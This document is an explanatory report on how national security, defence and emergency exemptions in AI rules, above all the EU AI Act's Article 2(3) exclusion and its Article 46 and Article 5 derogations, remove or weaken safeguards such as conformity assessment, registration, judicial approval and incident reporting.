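# National security and emergency exemptions in AI rules and what they do to safeguards

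## What exemptions are and which safeguards they can remove

An exemption in an AI law or policy frees some systems, or some uses of them, from duties that would otherwise apply. Most AI laws and policies contain exemptions for defence, intelligence work or emergencies. These range from a clause that excludes all military AI from a statute to a 24-hour grace period for police in urgent cases, and the safeguards that remain vary just as widely.

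Face recognition shows the range, because very different customers can buy the same product. Suppose a company sells software that compares faces on a live camera feed with a watchlist, and a shop in the European Union uses it to spot people it has barred for theft. The EU's AI Act, a general AI law that entered into force in August 2024, classes this kind of remote identification as high-risk. Under the text from the Council of the EU, the maker must put the software through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and enter it in an EU database. The shop must assign trained staff to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. These duties begin only on 2 December 2027, because an amending law of July 2026 postponed them (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The GDPR, the EU's general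 data protection law, already restricts what the shop may do with biometric data.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from running the same software live in a public square, except for three purposes: finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. An exception applies only if the country has passed a law permitting the practice, the police have assessed the effect on fundamental rights, and a judge or independent authority approves each use. The police face stricter rules than the shop but disclose less to the public, because their entry in the EU database goes into a closed section.

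The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI software that an intelligence service uses exclusively for national security. Even the Act's outright bans do not apply, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out in a note on the European Commission's draft guidelines. The service is subject to national law and to any oversight bodies its country has set up.

A missing rule can look much like an exemption. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), face recognition spread through police forces and private firms in the United Kingdom without any specific legislation. The government's consultation on a new framework, which opened in December 2025, proposed rules for law enforcement only. William Page, in *Two cameras, two rules*, argued for consistent standards across police and private users. If Parliament had legislated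 on the government's plan, the new law would not have covered British shops, without anyone having made a security case for excluding them.

### The forms an exemption takes

The broadest form is the scope exclusion, a clause that puts a class of uses entirely outside a law, as the AI Act does for military, defence and national security uses. A separate track also takes a class of uses out of the general rules but applies other rules to it, which in national security work are often partly secret. European data law has a separate track with published rules. The GDPR covers most handling of personal data, while a directive covers police and prosecutors. The AI Act builds on that split. A shop that uses an AI system to help make decisions about people must tell them so under the Act itself, while the police follow the directive's rules on what to disclose.

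A derogation is narrower because the rule still applies, but someone has permission to depart from it, usually for a limited time. Under Article 46 of the AI Act, a national market surveillance authority (the body that enforces the Act) may allow a specific high-risk system to be used before its maker has completed the conformity assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. An urgency clause lets an authority act first and seek approval afterwards. For example, police who cannot wait for a judge may switch on live face recognition and request authorisation within 24 hours.

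A waiver is an official's decision to release a particular system or use from a requirement. For instance, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive a senior review when there is an urgent military need. A secrecy exception, such as the closed section of the EU database, keeps the duty in place but limits who can see the result.

One operation can draw on several exemptions at once. A police force hunting a kidnapper at night may rely on an exception to the ban, an urgency clause that defers the judge's approval, permission to register the system late, and a secrecy exception for the register entry. Governments can also remove safeguards without a statutory exemption, by negotiating with a company or compelling it to drop limits it placed on its own product.

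### The safeguards at stake

A safeguard here means any duty, test, limit or review intended to stop an AI system from causing harm. The AI Act's high-risk rules contain most of the relevant kinds.

Some safeguards apply before anyone uses the system. The maker must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and pass the conformity assessment. Human control applies during use. The people overseeing the system need competence, training and real authority, and the police may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output of live face recognition. Makers must keep technical documentation for ten years so that others can reconstruct what happened. Registration lets outsiders know that the system exists. Under the incident reporting rules, a user who discovers a serious failure must inform the maker at once, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

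Independent review can come from a judge, a data protection authority or a testing body with no stake in the product. Remedies are for people affected by AI systems. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, and people may demand an explanation of certain decisions based mainly on a high-risk system's output.

Developers also set their own limits through their terms of use and the way they train their models. The recitals to the July 2026 amendments, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), list refusal training, usage restrictions and abuse detection among the measures that can stop a system from generating intimate images of people without their consent. If the law does not require such a limit, the company can lift it for one customer without an official's approval.

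A scope exclusion removes every safeguard in the law it belongs to. Other forms of exemption remove only some, and a quick reading may miss which ones. Article 46 allows the full assessment to be delayed, but the authority may grant this derogation only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. A public body using a system under that derogation may not have to send its fundamental rights assessment to the authority, but it must still carry out the assessment. In urgent cases, police may postpone both registration and the judge's approval, but Article 5, which contains the ban, does not similarly allow them to postpone their rights assessment.

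Counting the safeguards that remain can mislead, though, because they depend on one another. A right to complain is of little use to a person who never learns that a camera compared her face with a watchlist. The Act lets police omit "sensitive operational data" from incident reports, which makes the reports less useful to a regulator because the omitted data may explain the failure. EU or national law can also make exceptions to the right to an explanation. An exemption that covers only disclosure can therefore weaken review and remedies too.

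### Why lawmakers grant them

Part of the case for exemptions rests on the limits of a legislature's power rather than the merits of safeguards. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so an EU law on intelligence agencies' software would invite a legal challenge that it might well lose. Recital 24 of the AI Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Recital 24*, gives the treaty as one ground for excluding military and defence uses. It adds that public international law already governs defence policy and is the "more appropriate legal framework".

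The second point, that other law already provides the needed safeguards, is only partly right. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou notes in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, that EU data protection law still applies to most AI systems that process the personal data of people in the EU. That law also excludes national security activities, but the EU's Court of Justice has limited the exclusion, so EU rules apply when a state imposes duties on private firms in a field that EU law touches. EU law therefore applies when an agency orders a phone company to hand over records, but it may not apply when an agency collects the same information by its own means. Data protection law is also limited to personal data, so it does not require anyone to test whether a drone's vision system can tell a fighter from a farmer.

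A more practical reason for exemptions is secrecy. If a public register described an intelligence service's camera system, the people being watched would be among the first to read the entry. Another reason is speed, since a search for an abducted child may come too late if it has to wait a day for a signature. Armed forces can also argue that an adversary will not hold back its own systems while theirs are being assessed.

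Another argument for exemptions is that the technology is useful. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) cited 962 arrests that London's Metropolitan Police recorded between September 2024 and September 2025 as evidence of the value of face recognition. This is a real operational argument for using the technology, but a weaker one for exemptions, because the count does not show how many of those arrests would have been prevented by requiring a judge's prior approval.

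These reasons support exemptions of very different sizes. The EU excluded national security because it lacks competence in that area, but that gives a national parliament no reason to do the same. Secrecy justifies closing a register to the public, but a judge with a security clearance can still read it. The example of the abducted child is a good reason to allow approval a day late, but a much weaker reason to let a system operate without any review from outside the agency.

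### Why critics distrust them

The uses exempt from the rules are often those where mistakes do the most harm. The US legal scholar Ashley Deeks, in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, gives the example of the Department of Defense running computer vision over thousands of hours of drone footage to identify threatening activity and, potentially, targets. Deeks argues that two kinds of opacity compound each other. Classification already hides national security decisions from the public, while courts largely defer to the executive and Congress lacks the staff and expertise to keep up. Now the officials themselves may be unable to tell why a system made its recommendation. Overseers who struggled to find out whether a secret operation was lawful must also find out whether the software worked well, and who is responsible if it did not. Faiza Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black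 Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, adds that agencies do most of this AI work in classified settings.

Deeks worries that secrecy makes even competent people sloppy and prone to groupthink, and sees outsiders with different interests as a corrective. Deeks does not accuse officials of bad faith, and considers national security AI inevitable. If Deeks is right about secrecy, the secrecy that justifies an exemption is also a reason to want more checking within it.

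Another objection is that the terms used in exemptions can be stretched. In a paper on the draft AI Act, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether an exclusion for "military purposes" would cover peacekeeping, conflict prevention or helping other countries fight terrorism. The final text adds defence and national security, which widens the exclusion without defining its limits. Vogiatzoglou finds that the line between national security and ordinary public security is blurred in definitions, in rhetoric and in the institutions that handle them.

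The case of Clearview AI, a US company that sells searches of a huge face database, shows how much the boundary of an exemption can matter. In May 2022 the UK's data protection regulator fined the company about £7.5 million over its handling of UK residents' data. A first tribunal held that data protection law did not apply because Clearview's clients were foreign law enforcement or national security bodies, according to the law firm RPC's note *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection*. The regulator appealed, and the Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), which considered how far the law excludes a private company's processing when it serves such clients. EM Law (2025) summarises the decision as meaning that a commercial firm does not acquire a state's immunity merely by supplying foreign police.

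Critics make the same complaint about exceptions inside a law. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, the campaign group Statewatch warned the UK against copying the AI Act, whose safeguards it called "at best vague and at worst circumventable". This criticism concerns the Act's wording rather than how the police behave under it. Critics also fear a ratchet effect, in which governments never fully give back the powers they gain in a crisis.

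Weak scrutiny is the hardest of these objections to answer. A court can settle a disputed definition, as the Upper Tribunal did, but only if somebody outside knows enough to bring the case. The regulator knew about Clearview, but it is much less likely to hear about a classified system that an agency built for itself.

### Six questions for any exemption

An exemption's label reveals little about its effect, so it helps to ask the same six questions about each one: who may invoke it, on what grounds, who must approve its use, how long it lasts, who learns of it, and what happens if approval is refused. The last question is easy to overlook, but approval after the event is a formality unless refusal has consequences. Even strong consequences have limits. If the police make an arrest before approval is refused, deleting the data afterwards does not undo the arrest.

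The table applies the questions to two of the opening examples, using the AI Act alone.

| Question | Police start live face recognition urgently | An intelligence service uses it exclusively for national security |
|---|---|---|
| Who invokes it? | The police force | Nobody has to; the purpose of the use is enough |
| On what grounds? | One of the three permitted purposes, plus a justified urgency | Exclusive use for national security |
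| Who must approve? | A judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding | Nobody |
| How long does it last? | Up to 24 hours before the police must request approval; any approval covers only the time strictly necessary | As long as the purpose remains exclusive |
| Who learns of it? | The market surveillance and data protection authorities, without sensitive operational data; the public sees yearly totals | Nobody |
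| What follows a refusal? | The police stop at once and delete the data and results | No one is in a position to refuse |

"Nobody" in the right-hand column means nobody under the AI Act. National intelligence law may name a judge, a minister or a parliamentary committee instead, depending on the country.

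## How the EU AI Act excludes military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the AI Act contains the exclusion, and Recital 24 explains how lawmakers meant it to work. A recital is part of an EU law's preamble, so courts use it to interpret the articles, but it creates no duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces both texts. Small differences between them cause some of the uncertainty about the exclusion.

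### The wording

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law or affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work. The main exclusion covers AI systems "where and in so far" as someone supplies them, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether or not anyone has modified them. The article also excludes systems that have not been supplied in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes. Without this last exclusion, the Act could apply to a foreign company that runs face searches on servers abroad and sends the matches to a European intelligence service, because the Act generally covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU.

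The phrase "where and in so far" ties the exclusion to particular acts rather than to a product for its whole life. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) define these acts as placing on the market, putting into service and use. Placing on the market is the first commercial supply of a system in the EU, paid or free. Putting into service covers supply for first use and an organisation's use of software it developed itself. Use covers any later point in the system's life. Since each act can have its own purpose, the AI Act may apply to one user of a program but not to another.

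"Exclusively" means that a supplier falls under the Act if its system has even one purpose that is not excluded. Recital 24 omits the word from its first sentence but later confirms that the Act covers a system supplied for both an excluded purpose and another purpose, such as law enforcement.

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service as fully as the service itself. The European Commission reads the exclusion as depending on the purpose of the use rather than the user's identity, so state bodies, including the military, can still fall under the Act. A defence ministry that used AI to screen applicants for civilian desk jobs would struggle to claim a military purpose, and soldiers who used face recognition to help the police at a festival would be doing law enforcement. The Commission also considers Europol,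 the border agency Frontex and the EU's other security agencies to be covered by the Act.

Recital 24 bases the exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. That article also lists maintaining law and order among the state functions the EU must respect, yet the AI Act regulates the police in some detail, so the treaty alone does not explain which activities the Act excludes. For national security, the recital also cites the operational needs of the work and the "specific national rules" that govern it. This reasoning assumes that such rules exist, but the Act does not require a country to have any for the exclusion to apply.

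A national parliament could presumably fill the gap by imposing the Act's duties on its own intelligence services. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports that Irina Orssich of the AI Office, the Commission department that coordinates enforcement, said member states may adopt stricter rules than the Act but not looser ones.

### What falls away

When the exclusion covers a system, none of the Act's bans or duties apply to it, and the regulator has no power to ask questions about it.

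The bans matter most for now because they already apply. The ban on live face recognition in public places covers only law enforcement, so it would often not cover an intelligence service even without the exclusion. Other bans apply to everyone. They prohibit building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or CCTV footage, and sorting people by their biometric data to infer their political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. They also prohibit subliminal or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. An intelligence service might want to do any of these things, and because of the exclusion, the Act does not stop it.

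Two more bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes an exception for authorities that lawfully generate abuse material to investigate crime. An intelligence service pursuing national security purposes needs no such exception. If it fabricated intimate images to discredit a foreign official, it might break national criminal law but would not breach the AI Act.

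The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were postponed to December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. A year from now, the exclusion will therefore exempt military and national security uses from far more duties than it does today, even if its wording does not change.

### One face-recognition system, three users

Suppose a company in the EU builds a face-recognition system under contract to a national intelligence service, which uses it to track suspected foreign agents. During development, a separate exclusion for research and development covers most of the work. Once the company delivers the system, the national security exclusion applies, so neither the company nor the service has to comply with the Act.

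The company must still be careful how it describes its product. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the one its maker gives in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn that a disclaimer will not keep a system out of the high-risk class if the marketing promotes high-risk uses. That warning concerns classification rather than the national security exclusion, but a regulator could look at the same evidence to decide whether "exclusively" is true, and a stand at a police trade fair would count against the company.

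Suppose the intelligence service then lends the system to the border police for six months to look for wanted criminals at a ferry port. The Act applies from the first day, because Recital 24 covers temporary as well as permanent changes of purpose. The recital makes the border police responsible for ensuring that the system complies, not the company or the intelligence service. The European Commission adds that the police must verify this before they start using it.

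This arrangement makes the party least able to ensure compliance responsible for it. The border police would need test results and technical documentation from a company that had no duty under the Act to produce them, and the intelligence service may have classified whatever exists. The police might also take on the full duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and supplies it under their own name. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on those duties. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle whether this applies when one agency lends a system to another.

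A government might try to claim the exclusion for border control by calling it a matter of national security. The Commission's guidelines weaken that claim because they treat preventing crime and threats to public security as law enforcement. But Vogiatzoglou warns that some member states might be eager to stretch the exclusion to cover border management.

Finally, the company sells the system to a chain of sports stadiums. The company is now an ordinary provider and must meet the high-risk requirements once they apply. The stadiums take on the duties of a deployer, an organisation that uses the system. Because the product is now dual-use, the company must ensure that it complies even though one of its customers is an intelligence service. The service can use its own copy as before.

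Vogiatzoglou concludes that developers serving both markets will have to make at least two kinds of system, one compliant and one not, but also doubts that investing in a separate version just to avoid the Act would pay. If companies agree, some intelligence services will end up with software that meets the Act's standards because selling everyone the same product was cheaper, though no law would require the services to keep it compliant.

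Under the AI Act's amended transition rules, a company that lawfully supplies one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin may keep selling the same model without extra obligations until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council wrote this rule with ordinary products in mind, and it is unclear whether a delivery to an intelligence service counts as the first unit. If it does, the company could sell the same unassessed design to stadiums in 2028. A regulator would probably object that a delivery exempt from the Act cannot start a grace period under it, which seems the more sensible reading.

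### When the military adopts a civilian product

Recital 24 provides that a system placed on the market for civilian or police purposes should not fall within the Act when someone uses it, with or without modification, for military, defence or national security purposes. The words "in so far" in Article 2(3) limit this exclusion to that use. If an army adopts such a system, the company still owes its duties under the Act for the version it sells to everyone else.

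An army might buy a commercial camera system certified for guarding warehouses and mount it on drones to look for enemy vehicles. It would still receive the documentation, risk analysis and measured error rates that the company produced before the sale. But those error rates are for warehouses, and may be of very little use in predicting how well the system works 300 metres above a muddy field. The Act does not require the army to test the system again for its new purpose, assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs or report serious failures.

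The exclusion can also keep civilian users from learning about faults. If the drone crews discover that the software fails badly in fog, the Act does not require them to tell the company, and military secrecy may prevent them from doing so. The warehouses using the same software would then have to find the fault themselves.

The distinction between users looks most arbitrary in terrorism cases. The EU Court's definition of national security includes terrorist activities, while the Act also has specific rules for police who use live face recognition to prevent a terrorist attack. A police team and a national security team could therefore use the same software to look for the same suspect, and only the police would need a judge's approval under the Act.

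### General-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind the main chatbots, can perform many different tasks. Companies build them into systems, which are the products people operate. The Act regulates models separately from systems. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, with some relief for open-source releases. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

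The main exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems. The omission of military models looks deliberate, because two other exclusions in the same article, for scientific research and for development before release, cover "AI systems or AI models". The article's opening list of what the Act regulates also names general-purpose models separately.

When a defence ministry buys access to a frontier model that is also on general sale in the EU, the Act does not cover the ministry's own system, but the company providing the model must still evaluate it and address its systemic risks. These duties are a limited safeguard because they apply to the company and do not let a regulator ask what the ministry does with the model.

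It is less clear how the Act applies to a general-purpose model built only for defence. Read literally, the Act requires a company that sells such a model to a European army to meet the usual duties, because placing a model on the EU market is defined by commercial supply and a sale to a ministry is commercial. A model that a ministry's own laboratory trains and keeps would probably be exempt from those duties, because the Act covers general-purpose models only when somebody places them on the market.

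There are two reasons to doubt the literal reading. First, Article 2(3) opens by protecting the member states' national security powers "in any event", and that sentence is not limited to systems. A government could argue that giving the Commission the documentation of a classified model would affect those powers. Second, the Commission, which alone enforces the rules on models, has described the exclusion loosely. Its *Defence Readiness Omnibus* (2025), a policy paper on speeding up defence investment, states that the Act does not regulate the development and use of "Artificial Intelligence" exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. One sentence in a policy paper is weak evidence of a legal position, but it makes it hard to imagine the Commission opening a case against a company over a model that only an army uses.

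Many cases will fall between public models and models built only for defence. A company might retrain its public model on military material and remove some of its refusals for a single defence customer. The wording of Article 2(3) does not settle whether the result is a new model or a version of the public one. If it is a version, the company's existing duties may extend to it. If it is new, the company can make all the arguments available for a model built only for defence.

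### How national security entered the text

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Its recital linked this exclusion to the EU's common foreign and security policy. Slovenia added national security to the exclusion later that year, when it held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation. Its text excluded systems for "military or national security purposes" and cited Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union.

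Civil society groups responded with their own text in the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, which seven other organisations endorsed. It would have limited the military exclusion to operations with military or defence implications, carried out by military forces under the EU's foreign and security policy. The groups opposed a blanket exclusion for national security. Governments would have had to show that each exemption was necessary and proportionate, and EU law would have continued to apply to any activity it already covered.

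The groups argued that the Act mostly required AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and did not tell governments what their security policies should be. They saw no reason to lower those standards for a state's most sensitive work. They also thought it impossible to decide in advance that a technology was exclusively for national security. They cited Pegasus, spyware nominally made for national security but allegedly also used in law enforcement and human rights abuses. They added that developers will not distinguish between a system for investigating organised drug crime and one for investigating a bomb threat.

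*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of EU ambassadors, which journalists at Investigate Europe obtained. It reports that at a meeting on 18 November 2022, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position. A source in the European Parliament said the battle over the exclusion was one of the toughest of the negotiations and that Parliament lost it.

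The minutes are good evidence that France led the defence of the clause, but not that France introduced it. The Slovenian text had excluded national security a year earlier, and the French representative spoke of maintaining the exclusion.

Maggiore and colleagues also warned that police could now freely use AI surveillance on climate protests if they had national security concerns. This assumes a broader exemption than the Commission's guidelines allow, since the guidelines, published two weeks later, treat police work as covered by the Act. But the guidelines are not binding, so a determined government might still try to use the exemption this way.

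The exclusion in the final text is wider than in the 2021 proposal in most respects. Besides the added purposes, it covers private bodies and foreign systems that supply only their output. An anonymous lawyer with the centre-right group in Parliament complained to the journalists that France could ask China to take satellite pictures and then buy the data. The exclusion is narrower in one respect, because the Commission had excluded systems "developed or used" for military purposes, which gave some weight to a system's origin. Lawmakers dropped "developed", so a system's military origin does not exempt it when a company sells it to the police.

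According to Computer Weekly's *EU’s AI Act fails to protect the rule of law*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law still objected to the clause, calling it a "blanket exemption" that would let governments introduce otherwise prohibited systems, such as mass biometric surveillance. Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, one of the groups behind the counter-proposal, called the clause a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for countries and companies.

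### The dispute over the EU Court's case law

Critics also argue that the clause conflicts with earlier rulings of the Court of Justice. On 6 October 2020 the Court decided two groups of cases about communications data. La Quadrature du Net concerned laws that made phone and internet companies retain customer data, and Privacy International concerned the bulk transfer of such data to British intelligence agencies.

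In La Quadrature du Net the Court defined national security for the first time. It covers the state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society, including by preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially those that directly threaten the population or the state, such as terrorism. The Court distinguished these threats from the general and permanent risk of disturbances, and from serious crime. Later judgments, which the European Commission cites in its guidelines, held that road safety and the organisation of the courts are not matters of national security.

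The definition of national security is hard to apply. Vogiatzoglou points out that EU law defines public security in very similar terms, so the distinction depends on how serious a threat is and whether it is present or foreseeable rather than permanent. A company cannot know this when it puts a product on the market. A terrorist threat that is acute when an agency orders software may have become permanent by the time the company delivers it.

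The Court also held that a government cannot make EU law inapplicable simply by announcing that a measure protects national security. In the same judgment, it distinguished what a state does entirely by itself from the duties it imposes on private companies, which stay subject to EU law.

In Vogiatzoglou's view, Article 2(3) arguably conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. The Court reserved the national security exception for purely governmental activity, while Article 2(3) extends it to private companies through the phrase "regardless of the type of entity". The Court's rulings interpret the EU's primary law, which ranks above an ordinary regulation like the AI Act, so a future judgment could narrow the exclusion to fit the earlier cases. Vogiatzoglou also sees a pattern, because in 2021 governments tried to put almost the same words into a proposed regulation on electronic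 privacy, which never became law.

The governments answer, as Recital 24 does, that the treaty makes national security their sole responsibility, that the work has special operational needs, and that national rules already govern it. On its own, this answer is weak, because the Court considered Article 4(2) in 2020 and still applied EU law to the phone companies.

A better argument for the exclusion is missing from the recital. In 2020, governments wanted national security to override existing EU law on what phone companies did with their customers' data. With the AI Act, Parliament and the Council were deciding how far a new law should reach, and the treaties do not oblige them to regulate everything they could. On this argument, a contractor whose system the Act never covered is not escaping any of its rules.

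That argument seems right for a system that an agency actually uses only for national security. It gives much less support to a government that applies the label to other uses. The Court has claimed the power to define national security, and a ministry that described routine border checks or the policing of protests as national security would have to satisfy the Court's definition. Vogiatzoglou's objection is strongest in such cases. Until one reaches the Court, the Commission and national authorities must enforce the limits of the exclusion, and their approaches may differ from country to country.

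### Changes and guidance since 2024

The July 2026 amendments did not change the exclusion in Article 2(3). The European Parliament and Council changed two other paragraphs of Article 2, on product safety and data protection law, and added a new paragraph to avoid duplicating duties for regulated products.

The AI Office now has exclusive power, with some exceptions, to supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group makes both. This may indirectly affect the national security exclusion, because an EU body will often be the first to judge such a company's claim that a system is exclusively for national security. For most other systems, a national authority still judges the claim first, and that authority belongs to the same state as the agency claiming the exclusion.

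The European Commission's defence package of June 2025 did not change the exclusion either. The Commission proposed wider defence exemptions from EU chemicals law, but for AI it only restated the existing position. It also reminded governments that they can set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for developing and testing AI, for high-risk systems relevant to defence. This suggestion makes most sense for dual-use products, because purely military systems fall outside the Act and do not need a sandbox under it.

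The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 are the main clarification of the exclusion. They confirm that it depends more on a system's purpose than on who provides or uses it, that dual-use systems must comply with the Act, and that the Act covers police work. They also state that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Governments have had little reason to test the Act's military and national security exclusions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the Act's bans began to apply, no authority had announced any action to enforce them. Three civil liberties groups have asked the Commission to open proceedings against Hungary over its use of face recognition, which they regard as a breach of the bans. Tech Policy Press' *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability* reports that Hungary had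 not invoked national security to justify this use, but warns that it easily could.

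## Emergency derogations inside the EU AI Act

Because the AI Act covers police work, a police force that urgently needs an AI system cannot normally rely on the national security exclusion in Article 2(3) and has to use the Act's emergency rules. Article 46 deals with whether a system is good enough to use before its maker has finished the conformity assessment, and Article 5 with whether the police are justified in using live face recognition at all. A force that switches on an unassessed live face recognition system during an attack must therefore satisfy both articles.

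### Article 46 step by step

Suppose floods cut off several towns and an emergency call centre wants software that ranks callers by urgency. The Act lists this use as high-risk, and the company selling the software has not finished its conformity assessment. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*, a derogation requires a "duly justified" request to the national market surveillance authority. The article does not restrict who may ask, so either the company or the call centre could make the request. It must concern specific systems, so an authority cannot clear a whole class of products in advance.

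The applicant needs an exceptional reason, which must be to protect public security, human life and health, the environment, or "key industrial and infrastructural assets". The floods would easily qualify. Other cases would be harder, because the Act does not define public security or explain which assets are key. Much also depends on how strictly an authority reads "exceptional".

A system authorised under the derogation must still meet the Act's substantive requirements, but a conformity assessment, under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46*, is the process of demonstrating that it does. The authority therefore has to conclude that the system complies before anyone has completed the assessment that would support that conclusion. Regulators do something similar when they authorise a drug in an emergency on partial evidence.

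Article 46 does not set a standard of proof. The authority in the flood case could require test results from thousands of past calls or accept a demonstration and the company's assurances, and the value of the safeguard depends largely on which it chooses.

For police and border systems, the Act at least requires an independent decision-maker. Article 74 requires governments to assign market surveillance to a data protection authority or a body with comparable independence, so an interior ministry cannot approve its own software. If a police face recognition system needs an outside assessment, the same authority carries it out. The authority will therefore know the system well when the police ask to use it before the assessment is complete, but no other national body has to review its decision.

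An authorisation covers only the authority's own country and lasts for "a limited period" while the assessment continues. Article 46 requires the parties to complete the assessment without undue delay but sets no maximum period, so a slow assessment prolongs the derogation.

The authority must inform the European Commission and all other member states of the authorisation, though it may leave out sensitive operational data, meaning police information whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The Commission and the other member states then have 15 calendar days to object. If nobody does, the Act treats the authorisation as justified. If a member state objects, or the Commission thinks the authorisation breaches EU law or rests on an unfounded finding of compliance, the Commission consults the authorising country and the companies involved, then decides whether the authorisation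 is justified. If it is not, the national authority must withdraw it.

Article 46 does not suspend the authorisation during this review, and it sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. The call centre could use the software throughout the floods and stop before the Commission had ruled. The review is therefore more useful for ending a prolonged derogation than for preventing an unjustified one.

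None of this applies to AI in products such as medical devices, for which Article 46 allows only the derogations in the safety law covering that product.

### When police and rescuers act first

Police and civil protection authorities may put a high-risk system into service without first asking the market surveillance authority. The urgency must be justified, and there must be either exceptional reasons of public security or a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to someone's life or physical safety. Protecting the environment or industrial assets is not a sufficient ground. The threat has to be imminent only when the authority relies on the life and safety ground, so a police force that cites public security does not have to show that anyone is in immediate danger.

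The authorities must request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. Article 46 sets no limit in hours, so a short operation could be over before anyone files the request. The market surveillance authority has no deadline to answer, and the police may keep using the system while they wait. If it refuses, they must immediately stop using the system and discard all its results and outputs.

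Refusals are also harder to learn about than approvals. Article 46 requires an authority to inform the Commission and other member states only of the authorisations it issues. The authority need not tell them about an urgent use it considered unjustified, although such cases would best reveal how police treat the clause.

### Live face recognition under Article 5

The rules on live face recognition are stricter and more exact. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* lists three permitted purposes, each with its own threshold. A search for victims of crime must be for specific people. A threat to life or safety must be specific, substantial and imminent, but for a terrorist attack a "genuine and foreseeable" threat is enough. A suspect's alleged crime must be on the Act's list, which includes murder and armed robbery, and must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in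 custody under national law.

Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, not to find out who is in a crowd. A country that permits the practice must send its rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them, and may make them stricter than the Act.

Before approving a use, the judge or independent authority must see objective evidence or clear indications that it is necessary and proportionate, and that the police have limited the period, area and people they are looking for to what is strictly necessary. The judge or authority must also weigh the harm that might occur without the system against the consequences for everyone it would affect.

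The urgency clause gives police up to 24 hours to request this approval and lets them register the system late. If the judge refuses, they must delete "all the data, as well as the results and outputs". Article 46 requires police to delete only the results and outputs, so they could keep the underlying images and run the same search again on another system, though data protection law may still require them to delete the images.

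The Commission publishes yearly totals compiled from reports by the market surveillance and data protection authorities. These reports must include the number of decisions on requests for approval and their results, so refusals by judges should appear in the totals. The Act does not require the totals to show how many uses began under the urgency clause. Without that number, the public cannot tell whether police usually request approval before use or only afterwards.

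These rules do not cover one common police practice. Under a recital, police may use an information system, without a judge's approval, to check the identity of someone they have stopped in the street who refuses or is unable to identify themselves.

### What the public register leaves out

Article 49 of the amended Act puts police, migration, asylum and border systems in a closed section of the EU database that only the Commission and the authorities supervising these systems can read (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, 2026). The entries are also shorter, because the company does not have to describe the data the system uses or its operating logic, or upload its certificate, declaration of conformity or instructions for use.

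The agency using the system enters its own details and a link to the company's entry. Other public bodies must also add summaries of their fundamental rights and data protection assessments. Police and border agencies must carry out both assessments but do not have to add the summaries, so a lawyer or journalist cannot find even a summary of the conclusions, and the supervisory authority has to obtain them by other means.

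The case for secrecy is reasonable for a system that tracks drug traffickers but much weaker for software that helps officials examine asylum applications, which the closed section also covers. A government might reply that applicants would manipulate the software if they knew how it worked. That could justify withholding those details, but it hardly justifies hiding the software's existence from the public.

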